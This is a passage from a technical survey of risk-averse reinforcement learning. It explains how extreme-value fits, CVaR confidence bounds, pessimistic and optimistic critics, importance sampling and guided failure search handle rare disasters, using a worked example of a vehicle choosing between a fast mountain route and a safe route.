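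In longer tasks, the loss to control is the total over an episode. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (Davar, Godin and Garrido, 2024) adjusts a policy without a critic. Its algorithm, POTPG, runs the policy many times, fits the curve to the largest total losses and estimates the CVaR. It then changes the policy's parameters slightly, one at a time, to find which changes lower the estimate.

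In the first test, each update used 2,000 simulated losses and the agent minimised the CVaR of the worst 0.2%, so plain averaging relied on only four losses. POTPG found the best policy faster, and its advantage was greatest when the tail was heaviest, at $\xi = 0.8$. But the simulated losses followed a generalised Pareto distribution exactly, so the method's main assumption was true by construction.

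Their second test lacked this advantage. A bank has sold a call option, which lets the buyer purchase a share at a fixed price, so the bank loses money if the share price rises sharply. It can offset some of this risk by buying other options, but they are expensive. The policy's only parameter is the fraction of the risk to offset. A brute-force search with a million simulated price paths per setting found that the best value was about 60%. With only 1,000 paths per update, the worst 0.1% is a single path. POTPG came closer to the best value than averaging did, and its lead was larger with 1,000 paths than with 10,000, but neither method converged on the exact answer.

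POTPG changes one parameter at a time, which is impractical for a neural network. The hedging network in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) has nearly 10,000 parameters, so POTPG would need nearly 10,000 extra evaluations for every update. Pérez Mendoza and Godin therefore wrote the fitted CVaR as a formula that a computer can differentiate with respect to all the parameters at once.

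The network decides each day how many shares to hold against a sold option. The share price starts at 100, and the option pays out only if the price is above 140 after 63 days, which usually takes a sudden jump. They compared a network trained on the fitted 99.9% CVaR with one trained on the plain average of the worst losses. On 100,000 new price paths the two did almost equally well. On 3,000 paths from the 0.1% with the highest option payouts, the results were quite different:

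| Hedging loss on the extreme paths | Trained on plain average | Trained on fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Largest | 114.27 | 84.36 |

Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn that this does not imply an equal reduction in overall risk. In an earlier comparison of the same two training objectives, both networks ended with nearly the same 99.9% CVaR on validation data, the quantity training was meant to minimise.

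The jumps are a separate cause of loss, like the disaster on the fast route, but they were in the training data. With the published settings, a jump occurs on about 2.5% of paths. The networks trained on 50,000 to 400,000 paths, so even the smallest training set would have contained more than 1,000 jumps.

### Fitting the curve to a critic's own predictions

Somayaji NS, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*, added the curve to a distributional critic. They distrust ordinary quantile critics because estimates of extreme quantiles vary so much from sample to sample. For the quantile $\theta_\tau$ at level $\tau$, estimated from $N$ independent samples, the variance is approximately

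$$\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{\tau(1-\tau)}{f(\theta_\tau)^2}$$

where $f(\theta_\tau)$ is the probability density at the quantile. The numerator shrinks towards the extremes, but in a long tail the squared density shrinks much faster. In the worked example with 5,000 losses, moving from the 95% quantile to the 99.9% quantile makes the numerator about 48 times smaller and the squared density about 12,000 times smaller. The standard error rises from 0.06 to 0.98.

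Their agent, EVAC (short for extreme valued actor-critic), keeps quantiles for the bulk of the distribution and uses a generalised Pareto curve above the 96% level. Training repeats three steps:

1. Draw samples of the next state's loss, 96% of them from the critic's lower quantiles and 4% from the curve.
2. Train the critic's quantiles on targets built from these samples and the observed loss.
3. Refit $\xi$ and $\sigma$ to the critic's own quantiles above the 96% level.

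Somayaji NS and colleagues offer a proof that the curve reduces the variance of extreme quantile estimates. With a threshold at the 95% level, their formulas give a variance at the 99.9% level that is about 20 times smaller. But the comparison gives both methods the same number of samples, and only 5% of real losses lie above the threshold. Correcting for this leaves a difference of about 2% between the two variances. The curve still needs somewhat less data, because it has only two parameters to estimate. Fitting them to the 250 recorded excesses by maximum likelihood would reduce the standard error from 0.98 to about 0.77.

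They tested EVAC on simulated robots that have a small chance of a penalty on each step they spend in a forbidden region, such as above a speed limit. The table compares EVAC with three other cautious agents that use quantile critics.

| Task | Chance of a penalty per forbidden step | Forbidden steps, EVAC | Forbidden steps, other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5% | 2.9% | 17% to 41% |
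| Hopper | 5% | 3.7% | 11% to 56% |
| Walker2d | 5% | 3.0% | 15% to 20% |
| Navigation, one large hazard | 5% | 0% | 11% to 18% |
| Navigation, several small hazards | 3% | 2.6% | 13% to 22% |

EVAC clearly stayed out of the forbidden regions more often than the other methods, but it sometimes earned less reward. In Walker2d it earned 173, compared with 588 for the best of the other methods.

In slides for ICLR 2025, Somayaji NS and colleagues call a 5% chance of these penalties per step an "extreme rare risk". At that rate, a HalfCheetah agent that spent a fifth of its 100,000 training steps above the speed limit would incur about 1,000 penalties, so they were not rare in the sense that matters for the fast route. When the researchers lowered the chance from 10% to 5% and then 3%, EVAC's share of forbidden steps rose from 1.1% to 2.9% and then 6.4%.

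The results also depended heavily on the threshold. Moving it from the 96% level to the 90% level raised the share of forbidden steps in HalfCheetah from 2.9% to 35%. Oddly, the CVaR of the return was better at the 90% level, at 184 compared with 157. In another variant of HalfCheetah, where the size of the penalty varied continuously, EVAC took the fewest forbidden steps but had the worst CVaR of the four agents. Taking fewer forbidden steps evidently doesn't guarantee a better CVaR, and EVAC reduced forbidden steps much more consistently than it improved the CVaR.

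In *EX-DRL*, Malekzadeh, Poulos and colleagues (2024) use a similar critic to hedge options over 30 days. Like EVAC, their method fits the curve to the critic's own most extreme quantiles, here the worst 5%. They chose this threshold by testing four values, and force $\xi$ to lie between 0 and 1, so the tail is always heavy.

Malekzadeh and colleagues compared the agent with and without the curve on 5,000 simulated scenarios. When both versions minimised the 99% CVaR in a volatile market, the outcome at the worst 1% point was −13.00 with the curve rather than −14.58, while the average outcome was slightly worse, at −5.35 rather than −5.25. At two of the lower volatility levels, the agent with the curve did slightly worse overall, which they attribute to using one threshold for all levels. Share prices in the simulation move without sudden jumps, so the worst losses arise in the same way as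 moderate ones, which is when extrapolation should work.

### Why the curve misses the fast route's disaster

Somayaji NS and colleagues list "the power to extrapolate to unseen data points" as one of the curve's advantages. The example with 5,000 losses supports this for losses from a single process. Extrapolation is harder for the fast route, because the disaster is not just an unusually bad ordinary trip.

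After 5,000 clean trips, every return is 10, so every loss is −10. Above a threshold of −10 there are no excesses, and above any lower threshold they are all equal. Davar and colleagues (in their hedging test) and Pérez Mendoza and Godin estimate the shape by matching the mean $\bar Y$ and variance $S^2$ of the excesses:

$$\hat\xi = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\bar Y^2}{S^2}\right)$$

This formula is undefined when the variance is zero. Both algorithms use the plain average when they find no acceptable fit, so the CVaR of the return would be 10 at every level.

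EVAC has the same problem once training has moved all the critic's quantiles to 10, because none are then above the threshold to fit. Since EVAC fits the critic's quantiles rather than the data, it can also miss a disaster that did happen. If one of the 5,000 trips had ended in disaster, a critic with QR-DQN's 200 quantiles would leave it out, and so would a curve fitted to those quantiles.

Real trips vary a little, so the method has some variation to fit. Suppose ordinary returns follow a normal curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. Matching the mean and variance of the worst 5% gives a shape of about −0.13 and a scale of about 0.47. Because the shape is negative, the fitted distribution has a worst possible return, about 4.8, so it gives a return of −1,000 a probability of exactly zero, which is less than a fitted normal curve gives it. The 1% CVaR is about 7.3, as it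 was for the normal curve.

A test of fit would not reveal the problem, because the curve describes the recorded trips well. Pérez Mendoza and Godin point out that passing such a test does not show that the true tail follows the curve.

The theorem guarantees nothing here either. The original fast route does not meet its condition because it has only two possible returns. Any loss above a threshold between −10 and 1,000 is exactly 1,000, so the excesses never follow a smooth curve. If disaster losses were spread around 1,000, the condition could hold. But the theorem describes what happens as the threshold approaches the largest possible loss. A threshold that high would lie among the disaster losses, so fitting a curve above it would require recorded disasters.

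Assuming a heavier tail does not solve this. A curve starting at the same threshold with a scale of 0.42 would need a shape of about 1.3 to give the disaster its true probability of 0.0001, and the CVaR would then be infinite. Under that curve, about five trips in 5,000 would also have returns below −40, but the records contain none. A single generalised Pareto curve cannot represent a large gap between ordinary trips and disasters.

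One recorded disaster would raise the estimate of $\xi$ from −0.13 to almost 0.5, the upper limit of the formula above, even with the same variation in ordinary trips. The fitted tail, which ends at 4.8 without a disaster in the data, would then depend on that one trip for its whole shape.

### Training an agent to have a predictable tail

In May 2026, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) proposed changing the agent instead of the method of extrapolation. It starts from a forecasting method that Jones and colleagues published in 2025. The method gives every test input a score for how close the system came to failing, so it can be used even if no test ends in failure. It then plots the logarithm of the share of inputs above each score, fits a straight line to the highest scores and extends the line to estimate the worst score in a much larger deployment. A straight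 line on this plot corresponds to a generalised Pareto curve with $\xi = 0$.

Schwarzer and Niekum split the error of this forecast into parts. One is noise, whose distribution differs between systems only in scale. Another arises because the tail isn't straight. A third, which they call the occupancy term, appears when deployment contains a rare, high-risk kind of input that the test set lacks, and it always makes the forecast too low. The fast route has the same problem. Schwarzer and Niekum conclude that if scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones, no forecaster that sees only the common inputs can predict scores on the rare ones.

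They also found that forecasts were too low on real data. They scored eleven language models on user prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models.

To fix this, they train the agent on the forecast error. They repeatedly split a large collection of tasks into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, forecast the worst deployment scores from the test set, and adjust the agent to reduce the error. To keep the agent from becoming more predictable by performing worse, they block any adjustment to a score that would raise its risk.

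One experiment used a grid where an agent must reach a goal. About 0.15% of the layouts contain many traps, and the rest contain none. A test set of 96 layouts has no trap layouts about 87% of the time, while a deployment of 1,920 layouts has about three trap layouts on average. The risk score is the agent's regret, which is the gap between the best possible return and the return the agent gets.

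| Training | Reduction in squared forecast error | Reduction with later calibration |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 6-fold |
| Maximising return | 15-fold | 26-fold |
| Reducing forecast error | 14-fold | 52-fold |

The calibration step corrects the forecasts using the training layouts. Without it, ordinary training for higher returns made the forecast just as accurate, but Schwarzer and Niekum's method reduced the worst regret more, to less than a third of its original value. The method had a clearer advantage with a language model instructed to keep a password secret. There it reduced the squared error about 60-fold, while the alternatives reduced it less than 6-fold.

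The agent could learn to handle trap layouts because the training collection contained them. As Schwarzer and Niekum acknowledge, their method needs scores on deployment-sized sets of tasks during training, and they tested it only on new examples of the kinds of task it had trained on. The method makes forecasts from small test sets more reliable once someone has found the rare kind of input. Errors on a kind that nobody has found are missing from the training loss, so training does not target them.

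Scoring how close a system came to failure is useful even without this training. Suppose the vehicle on the fast route measured how close the nearest falling rock came. On 250 of its 5,000 trips, a rock lands within 10 metres, and on those trips it comes an average of 1.6 metres closer than that. With $\xi = 0$, the estimated probability of a hit is

$$0.05 \times e^{-10/1.6} \approx 0.0001$$

which matches the true probability of disaster, although no rock has hit the vehicle and every return is still 10.

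This estimate is fragile because 250 near misses would leave the shape $\xi$ uncertain by about 0.12 in either direction. With the same average, a shape of 0.1 gives a probability of 0.00026 and a 1% CVaR of about −16, while a shape of −0.1 gives 0.00001 and about 8.9. The safe route's CVaR of 8 falls between the two. As with a prior, an engineer must also supply the return of −1,000 for a hit. Measuring the distance to rocks also gives no information about the chance of a brake failure.

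## From 2019: worst-case bounds and simulated failures

The fast route's 5,000 disaster-free trips are consistent with many disaster rates, and fitting a curve to ordinary trips can't identify the right one. An engineer can assume the worst case consistent with the record by reserving some probability for the lowest possible return. Alternatively, the engineer can generate disasters in a simulator and then correct for having made them too common. Both methods are mathematically sound, but each needs information that the trips don't provide.

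### How low could the CVaR be?

A confidence band starts from the recorded cumulative curve $F_n(z)$, which is the share of $n$ recorded returns that are $z$ or lower. It adds a margin wide enough to cover the true curve $F$ with a chosen probability. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a margin that works for any distribution. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for $\delta$ up to 0.5,

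$$F(z) \le F_n(z) + \epsilon \ \text{ for every } z, \qquad \epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

At 95% confidence, 5,000 trips give a margin of about 0.0173.

Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, used this band to bound CVaR. The worst distribution inside the band takes a probability of $\epsilon$ away from the highest recorded returns and moves it to $L$, the worst return that is possible at all. The CVaR of that distribution is the lower limit. If we sort the recorded returns as $z_1 \le \dots \le z_n$ and set $z_0 = L$, the limit is

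$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha \;\ge\; L + \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (z_i - z_{i-1})\,\max\!\Big(0,\; \alpha - \frac{i-1}{n} - \epsilon\Big)$$

(Thomas and Learned-Miller work with losses, so their version is an upper limit.)

Suppose the engineer knows that no trip can return less than −1,000. After 5,000 returns of 10, the limit on the 10% CVaR is about −165. The limit on the 1% CVaR is −1,000, because the margin of 0.0173 is larger than 0.01, so the band allows every outcome in the worst 1% to be −1,000. If every trip kept returning 10, the 1% limit would stay at −1,000 until the vehicle had made about 15,000 trips, and it would take about 3.8 billion trips to rise above the safe route's 8.

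The rule of three does much better than the band. On the same record it gave a limit of −50.6, and its limit rose above 8 after about 150,000 clean trips. The band is weaker because it has the same width everywhere, so it must be wide enough for the middle of a distribution, where chance alone often shifts the recorded share by more than half a percentage point in 5,000 trips. The recorded share of a very rare outcome varies far less.

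No method can reduce the 150,000 clean trips required without lowering the confidence. Suppose a method certified the fast route after 100,000 clean trips. If the true disaster probability were 0.00002, the 1% CVaR would be 7.98 and the certificate would be false. But the vehicle would still complete 100,000 clean trips about 14% of the time, so the method would issue a false certificate more often than the permitted 5%.

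These limits depend heavily on the worst possible outcome. The 2019 paper mistakenly claimed that the upper limit for losses does not depend on the largest possible loss. Thomas (2020) corrected this in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*, stating that the limit depends on the largest possible loss but not the smallest. The errata also repeat a drawback of the bound at cautious levels. Its margin grows as $1/\alpha$, whereas the margin of an older bound by Brown grows as $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$. Going from the 10% level to the 1% level multiplies the first margin by ten and the second by about three. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) describes the newer bound as very sharp in practice but sub-optimal in its dependence on $\alpha$.

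### Without a known worst return

If the engineer can't name a worst return, they can't compute a useful limit. *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (Bahadur and Savage, 1956) proved this for the mean, in a form that covers most families of distributions an engineer might want to allow. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) lists the conditions the family must meet: every distribution in it must have a finite mean, every number must be the mean of some member, and mixing two members must give another member.

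Suppose a method is given 5,000 returns of 10 from the fast route and calculates that the mean return is at least some number $B$. The same returns could come from a road where one trip in a million ends in disaster and the rest return 10. A vehicle would make 5,000 trips on that road without a disaster 99.5% of the time. If the disaster's return were minus a billion, the road's mean return would be −990, and if it were minus a trillion, the mean would be about minus a million. However low $B$ is, a bad enough disaster would put the mean below it, and the method would then be wrong 99.5% of the time. A method that has to be right 95% of the time on every road therefore can't give any lower limit on the mean after 5,000 trips without a disaster.

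The same is true of CVaR. It is never higher than the mean, so a valid lower limit on the CVaR would also be a valid lower limit on the mean.

A designer who wrote the reward function knows a worst return, at least in principle. If no single reward is below $R_{\min}$, and $R_{\min}$ is negative, then no discounted return is below $R_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. This limit is safe but usually very loose, because it allows for a disaster at every step forever. With a worst reward of −1,004 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is −100,400. By the rule of three, the 1% CVaR could then still be as low as about −6,000 after 5,000 clean trips, and the vehicle would need about 15 million clean trips instead of 150,000 to justify the fast route. The designer can bring the limit back to −1,000 only by also knowing that a disaster ends the trip.

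### Moving probability up or down

Confidence bands can also make an agent bolder. Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2020), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, wanted an agent to find a policy with a good CVaR from as little experience as possible, which requires trying actions whose results are still uncertain. They lower the critic's cumulative curve instead of raising it. For every return $z$ below the maximum,

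$$F(z) \;\leftarrow\; \max\!\Big(0,\; F(z) - \frac{c}{\sqrt{n(x,a)}}\Big)$$

where $n(x,a)$ counts how often the agent has taken action $a$ in state $x$, and $c$ sets the strength of the effect. This moves probability from the lowest returns to the highest possible one. With $c = 1$, the worst 10% of outcomes disappear from the estimate for an action that the agent has tried 100 times, and the worst 1% disappear for one it has tried 10,000 times. An action therefore looks attractive until the agent has tried it often enough to know better. For a fixed policy and a finite table of states, Keramati and colleagues proved that a large enough $c$ makes the estimated CVaR at least as high as the true one, with high probability.

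They tested the method on a simulator of type 1 diabetes, where the agent chooses insulin doses after meals. After tuning it on one simulated patient, they ran it on three others and compared it with an agent that explores by taking occasional random actions. Their method cut the share of training episodes with dangerously high or low blood sugar from 11.2% to 4.2%, from 2.3% to 1.4% and from 3.3% to 1.7% for the three patients. The optimistic agent was safer overall because it learned a good policy sooner.

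That works when each bad episode is tolerable. Keramati and colleagues recommend their method for outcomes that are "undesirable but not catastrophic". On the fast route with $c = 1$, the adjustment would erase a disaster probability of 0.0001 until the vehicle had made 100 million trips, by which time it would have had about 10,000 disasters.

An agent that learns offline, from a fixed set of records, has no use for this kind of optimism because it can't try anything. Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani (2021), in *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, therefore made the critic pessimistic. Their method, CODAC, subtracts a penalty $c(x,a)$ from every quantile of the training target:

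$$\tilde F^{-1}(\tau) = F^{-1}_{\text{target}}(\tau) - c(x,a)$$

The penalty is larger for actions that are rare in the data. If the recorded policy took an action with probability $\beta$ and a comparison policy would take it with probability $\mu$, the size of the penalty depends on $(\mu-\beta)/\beta$. Suppose the comparison policy chooses between two roads equally often. A road that makes up 10% of the records then scores 4, and one that makes up 90% scores −0.44. (A constant added to all the scores keeps the penalties positive.)

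CODAC lowers the whole return distribution, whereas Thomas and Learned-Miller's bound puts some probability on the lowest possible return. If the penalties on the fast route add up to 3, the critic predicts a return of 7 at every quantile level, so its CVaR is 7 at every $\alpha$ and it still gives no probability to the rare disaster's return of −1,000. Matching the true CVaR would take a penalty of 10.1 at the 1% level and 101 at the 0.1% level. If the fast and safe routes are equally common in the data, both get the same penalty and the fast route still scores higher.

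Ma and colleagues proved that, with high probability, a large enough penalty makes every predicted quantile a lower limit on the true one. But their proof assumes that the density of the return distribution is at least $\zeta$ everywhere in its range, and the error the penalty has to cover grows as $1/\zeta$. A disaster far below the ordinary returns nearly breaks this assumption. If a probability of only 0.0001 is spread over a range of about 1,010 below the fast route's ordinary returns, then $\zeta$ can be at most one in ten million. For two states, two actions, 5,000 trips and 95% confidence, the error term is more than a million, although no estimate within the range can be off by more than 1,010.

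Ma and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty by running the trained agent in the environment. On the fast route, 100 test runs would have a 99% chance of containing no disaster, so choosing the penalty this way would tend to produce one too small to keep the vehicle off that route.

They tested CODAC on two simulated navigation tasks in which crossing a certain region carries a small chance of a large penalty. The data came from an agent that maximised its mean return and often crossed the region. The table shows the results of 100 test episodes, averaged over five training runs. CQL is an earlier pessimistic method that learns only mean returns, and ORAAC maximises CVaR while imitating the recorded behaviour.

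| Agent | Point robot, 10% CVaR | Steps in risky region | Ant robot, 10% CVaR | Steps in risky region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODAC, maximising CVaR | −14.7 | 0 | −687 | 348 |
| CODAC, maximising the mean | −52.0 | 108 | −847 | 936 |
| ORAAC | −64.1 | 139 | −1,247 | 1,196 |
| CQL | −43.4 | 93 | −1,887 | 1,854 |

In the simpler task, the first agent learned to avoid the region completely, which the recorded agent had never done. The second agent used the same penalty but crossed the region about as often as CQL, so pessimism alone was not enough. Combining it with CVaR worked because the critic's data included costs from which it could learn the lower tail.

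### What pessimism costs

A limit based on the number of trips makes every rarely tried action look dangerous. With −1,000 as the worst return, any road with fewer than 299 clean trips has a 1% CVaR limit of −1,000, whether it runs along a cliff or across a car park. This corrects the vehicle's earlier preference for the rarely driven road B over road A. But a vehicle that always follows such limits never drives on a new road often enough to raise that road's limit above −1,000.

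If each route has 5,000 clean trips and the engineer allows for a disaster on either, such limits favour the fast route, at −50.6 against −52.5 for the other route. A uniform prior applied to both routes favours the fast route too.

Too much caution can stop an agent from finding the safe option. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) trained WCSAC, which limits the CVaR of its costs, in a maze with two paths. The short path has a small chance of a very high cost, while the long path has a fixed cost within the limit. When the chance of the high cost was low enough, the agent took neither path and never reached the goal. They think it explored too little because it overestimated the cost of the long path. Their own agent, which explores with optimistic estimates of both rewards and costs, learned to take the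 long path. Optimism about costs is acceptable here because the maze is simulated and a bad outcome harms nobody.

### Making disasters common in a simulator

In a simulator, an engineer can also decide how often disasters happen. Suppose that the simulator of the fast route produces a disaster on 10% of trips, although the true probability is 0.0001. Importance sampling corrects for the difference by giving each simulated trip a weight, namely the true probability of its outcome divided by the simulated one. A disaster gets a weight of $0.0001/0.1 = 0.001$ and an ordinary trip gets $0.9999/0.9 = 1.111$. If 1,000 simulated trips contain exactly 100 disasters, the estimated mean return is

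$$\frac{100 \times 0.001 \times (-1000) + 900 \times 1.111 \times 10}{1000} = 9.899$$

and the weighted share of disasters is 0.0001. The 1% CVaR is therefore −0.1, as it should be. The number of disasters varies from one batch of 1,000 trips to the next, which gives this CVaR estimate a standard error of about 1. Simulating disasters at their true rate would take about 1.1 million trips to reach the same accuracy.

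Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) brought this idea into reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*. They studied important, rare events that don't depend on the agent's actions, such as a rockfall at the mountain pass. Ordinary learning is slow there, and its estimates vary a lot. Their algorithms learn the mean returns of a fixed policy in a simulator with altered event probabilities, and use importance sampling to correct the results. They proved that the algorithms converge, both with a table of states and with an approximate critic.

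The weights correct the frequency of disasters in the data, but they don't remove the critic's limits. With the weights, the 100 simulated disasters have a combined weight of 0.0001. A QR-DQN critic with 200 locations would leave them out again, because its lowest level is 0.0025, far above that weight. A C51 critic with a lowest atom of −10 would still clip them. Without the weights, either critic would represent disasters as happening on 10% of trips.

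The result also depends on the disaster probability that the engineer assumes when setting the weights. With 0.00001 instead of 0.0001, the same 1,000 simulated trips give a 1% CVaR of 8.99, and the cautious vehicle takes the fast route. With 0.001, they give −91. The simulated trips provide no evidence about which probability is right, because the engineer chose how often disasters occur in them.

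### Searching for failures

Simulating rockfalls more often requires knowing that rocks are the danger, but the situations that are dangerous for a trained controller may be unknown. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, searched for them automatically. One test case was a simulated humanoid that has to stand without falling, trained for about 300,000 episodes with D4PG, a distributional method. The typical trained agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, so a test as long as the whole training run could have included no falls.

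Their search uses a second network that predicts the probability of failure from the starting conditions, such as the humanoid's initial pose or the shape of a racetrack. The final agent fails too rarely to train this network, so Uesato and colleagues trained it on failures that earlier, weaker versions of the agent had already produced during training. The search draws a batch of starting conditions, runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent fails. The table shows the average number of episodes before the first failure for the median of five agents.

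| Task | Random testing | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

For the humanoid, this reduced the expected search time from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. A simpler search that only repeated the starting conditions of past failures found no failures for one humanoid agent, which had learned to handle those cases but still failed in some others.

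Finding a failure is not the same as estimating its probability. For that, Uesato and colleagues used the predictor $f$ to guide importance sampling. If starting condition $x$ has natural probability $p(x)$, they sample it with a probability proportional to

$$p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$$

which minimises the variance of the estimate when $f$ is exact. Suppose that it rains at the mountain pass on 1% of days, that the true disaster probability is 1% in rain and practically zero otherwise, and that the predictor gives 1% for rain and one in a million for dry days. About half of the simulated trips are then in rain instead of one in 100. In 1,000 trips, roughly 500 are in rain and five of these end in disaster. Each rainy trip has a weight of about 0.02, so the estimated disaster probability is $5 \times 0.02/1000 = 0.0001$. An ordinary sample of 1,000 trips would probably contain no disaster.

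In the driving task, the guided method needed 750 episodes to estimate the failure probability to within a factor of three at 95% confidence, compared with 11,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000 instead of 510,000. Uesato and colleagues also used the method to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid from different stages of training. Random testing found no failures for 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36, while the guided method selected a version more than three times as reliable.

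A wrong predictor makes the estimate less efficient but does not bias it, as long as every failing condition has some chance of being selected. With a limited number of episodes, though, the sample will usually miss a failure to which the predictor assigns very little probability, and the estimate will be too low. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen if the final agent fails in a way that its weaker versions did not.

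### Choosing which step to simulate

Some simulators can restart from any state, so an engineer studying the fast route could simulate only the pass instead of the whole trip. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) works out how to divide a fixed number of simulated steps among states and actions to estimate a policy's CVaR as accurately as possible.

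Let $\sigma_g$ measure how much the random result of one step from state and action $g$ changes the CVaR estimate, adding up all the places where that step can occur in an episode. If $g$ receives a share $w_g$ of $N$ simulated steps, the average squared error is approximately

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_g \frac{\sigma_g^2}{w_g}$$

The best shares are proportional to $\sigma_g$. For two states with scales 1 and 3, equal shares give an error of $20/N$, and shares of one quarter and three quarters reduce it to $16/N$.

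The scales are unknown at first, so the method estimates them from a small pilot that samples every state and action equally often. It then allocates most of the remaining simulated steps in proportion to these estimates. In a gridworld beside a cliff, with 400 simulated steps per state and action, its squared error for the 10% CVaR was 76% lower than that of complete episodes with the same total number of steps. It was also 41% lower than when steps were allocated by how often the policy visits each state. Bourigault and colleagues also tested 18 versions of an inventory problem with supply disruption probabilities of 1%, 4% or 12%, and their method beat complete episodes in all of them.

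The basic method did less well when the pilot missed a rare result. In another test, language models answered multiple-choice questions and then reviewed their own answers several times. For two of the six models, the basic method's error was 1.38 and 1.77 times that of equal sampling, because a state whose pilot results all looked alike received few further samples. Averaging the shares with ones based on visits reduced the error to between 6% and 9% of equal sampling's error for all six models.

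The pilot would very likely miss the disaster at the mountain pass too. There is a 99% chance that all 100 simulated steps from the pass would give a reward of 6, in which case the estimated scale for the pass would be zero. Bourigault and colleagues prove that their method approaches the best possible accuracy as the budget grows, but they note that the guarantee applies to one fixed problem at a time and does not hold uniformly as events become rarer.

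They also show that focusing on the tail brings no advantage when failures are rarer than the CVaR level. If the highest possible return is $x^*$ and the probability of anything lower is less than $\alpha$, then

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Z] - (1-\alpha)\,x^*}{\alpha}$$

For the fast route at the 1% level, this is $(9.899 - 9.9)/0.01 = -0.1$. The CVaR is then the mean on a different scale, so the same division of the simulated steps is best for both. An error of 0.01 in the mean becomes an error of 1 in the CVaR.

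### What the simulator has to contain

All of these methods need a simulator in which the disaster can happen. If the designers left out rockfalls, no choice of weights, search or starting state will produce one. A simulator built from the 5,000 recorded trips has the same gap as the critic trained on them.

Two recent papers make it possible to calculate how accurate a simulator would have to be. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) and *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) bound the CVaR of one distribution using samples from another, given a limit on how far the two can differ. Thomas and Learned-Miller's bounds are a special case. For the fast route, a simulator without rockfalls differs from reality by at most 0.0001 at any point on the cumulative curve, but its 1%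 CVaR is off by 10.1. To justify the fast route against a value of 8, the engineer would need to know that the difference is below 0.00002. Even narrowing a 95% confidence band to 0.0001 would take about 150 million real trips.

The rate of disasters can come from other sources, since a rock that falls at the pass leaves traces even when no vehicle is underneath. Road crews may have counted rockfalls for decades, and weather stations record how often it rains. An engineer can use these figures to set the weights directly, although converting a rockfall count into a probability of being hit requires further assumptions about traffic and the width of the road.
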